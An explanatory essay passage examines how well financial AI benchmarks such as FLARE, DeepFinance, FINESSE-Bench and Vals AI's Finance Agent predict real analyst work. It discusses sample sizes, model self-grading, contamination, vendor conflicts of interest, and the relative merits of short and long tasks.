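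The Corliss task shows how much a wrong input can matter. Its reference solution values the company from its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), multiplied by 8.735, the typical ratio for similar companies. Debt and an adjustment for working capital then come off. In millions of dollars:

7.520 × 8.735 − 11.290 − 0.517 = 53.9

The 7.520 is "sustainable" EBITDA, which depends on which customer programmes the analyst expects to last. The company's EBITDA for the year, after corrections to the accounts, was 7.180. An analyst who used that figure and made no other mistake would give the committee a value of 50.9, about $3 million too low.

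Agents also found important evidence without acting on it. In one acquisition, moving the closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. In several attempts, leading models noted that the buyer could choose the date but did not work out the saving. These models would have received full marks on a short question such as "Who can choose the closing date?"

Omissions are equally hard to see in a test where each answer is a single label or number. Someone who asks a chatbot about withdrawing pension savings may not know that a deadline is relevant, so an answer that leaves it out can be accurate in every sentence and still cost them money. Omissions were the most common kind of failure in Saturn's test, but no FLARE dataset could have detected them.

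### The same doubts about the newer tests

Realistic tasks strengthen the extrapolation inference but often weaken the two inferences before it. DeepFinance has only 21 tasks, so the 95% interval for its best score runs from 49.5% to 66.2%, and Hahn and colleagues report that the top four models are statistically indistinguishable. Running each task ten times doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks, and 84 criteria aren't 84 independent questions, because one wrong earnings figure can cause a dozen later checks to fail.

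DeepFinance would need roughly 370 tasks of the same kind to reduce the margin of error to 2 points either way. At 27 hours each, these would take one professional about 10,000 hours, or some five years. Hahn and colleagues also give no score for professionals under the same criteria, so the remaining 42.4% can't be read as the distance to human performance. An analyst working to a deadline might miss many of the criteria too.

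Scoring depends more on judgement as answers get longer. FINESSE-Bench uses GPT-5.2 to mark every answer, including GPT-5.2's own. Judging whether an agent's assumption was reasonable is harder than checking whether a label matches, and two investment bankers could disagree about it. Experts reviewed DeepFinance's criteria and traced disputed grades back to the files, which should help, but the paper doesn't report how often independent graders agree.

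Vals AI keeps its Finance Agent questions private, which makes them less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't audit the answers as they have with FinQA. An audit would be useful because some of the rankings are surprising. Muse Ember, which cost six cents per question, scored three points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which cost $7.98. The cheaper model may be better at this task, or the more expensive one may work badly with the test's tools. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026) notes that version 2 of the benchmark gave partial credit, another judgement that only Vals AI can check.

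FINESSE-Bench takes its questions from public websites and training materials, and does not fully document the source of each one. Some models may have trained on these questions.

Companies with products to sell made several of these tests. Julius, which produced DeepFinance, sells an AI tool for data analysis, and FINESSE-Bench comes from a financial technology firm. Saturn sells AI to more than 750 financial advice firms, so a finding that consumers can't trust ordinary chatbots is good for its business. The results may still be right, and strict marking is defensible for tax advice, where a missing deadline can be as harmful as a wrong one. But choosing strict marking over partial credit can change the main finding, so it would be better if someone with no product to sell had made that choice.

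Even the longest tasks are more self-contained than a real job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three general tests of realistic digital work. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession. The same applies to DeepFinance. Its data rooms contain enough information to complete each task, and Hahn and colleagues switched off the function that lets agents ask questions.

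### The case for short tasks

Short tasks are cheap to run. Running DeepSeek-R1 on all of FLAME cost about $260, whereas the 210 attempts behind GPT-6 Astra's DeepFinance score cost about $1,400, at $6.73 per attempt. A firm can afford to compare ten models with five prompts each on short tasks, but probably not on deal assignments.

They are also much easier to check. Anyone who doubts a label in FPB can read the sentence and form an opinion in seconds. Checking one model's DeepFinance score means reviewing about 17,600 judgements, many of which require experience with acquisitions. Researchers could find the errors in FinQA's answer key because each question has one answer and the source page is public. A similar share of errors in a private set of grading criteria might go unnoticed for years.

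A failure on a short task is also easier to interpret. If a model calls a profit warning positive, it has misread the sentence or misunderstood the label. If a model recommends the wrong price for Corliss, the cause could lie in any of 18 files or dozens of steps. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complex ability separately for this reason, and short tests are a good way to do that.

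Low scores also support firmer conclusions than high ones. A model that can't find the revenue in a table is unlikely to value a company correctly, but one that does may still fail for other reasons. The FINESSE-Bench results fit this pattern. The two models that scored below 82% on the public datasets both scored below 50% on the exam-like questions, while models above 85% ranged from 57% to 88%. A bank could sensibly use short tests to eliminate weak models and save the expensive tests for the few that remain.

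Some jobs consist of short tasks. For example, news providers, compliance departments and investment funds label large numbers of headlines, filings and customer messages, one at a time, from a fixed list of labels. Predicting a model's performance on this work from a test with the same labels and similar texts requires hardly any extrapolation, and DeepFinance would be the less relevant benchmark.
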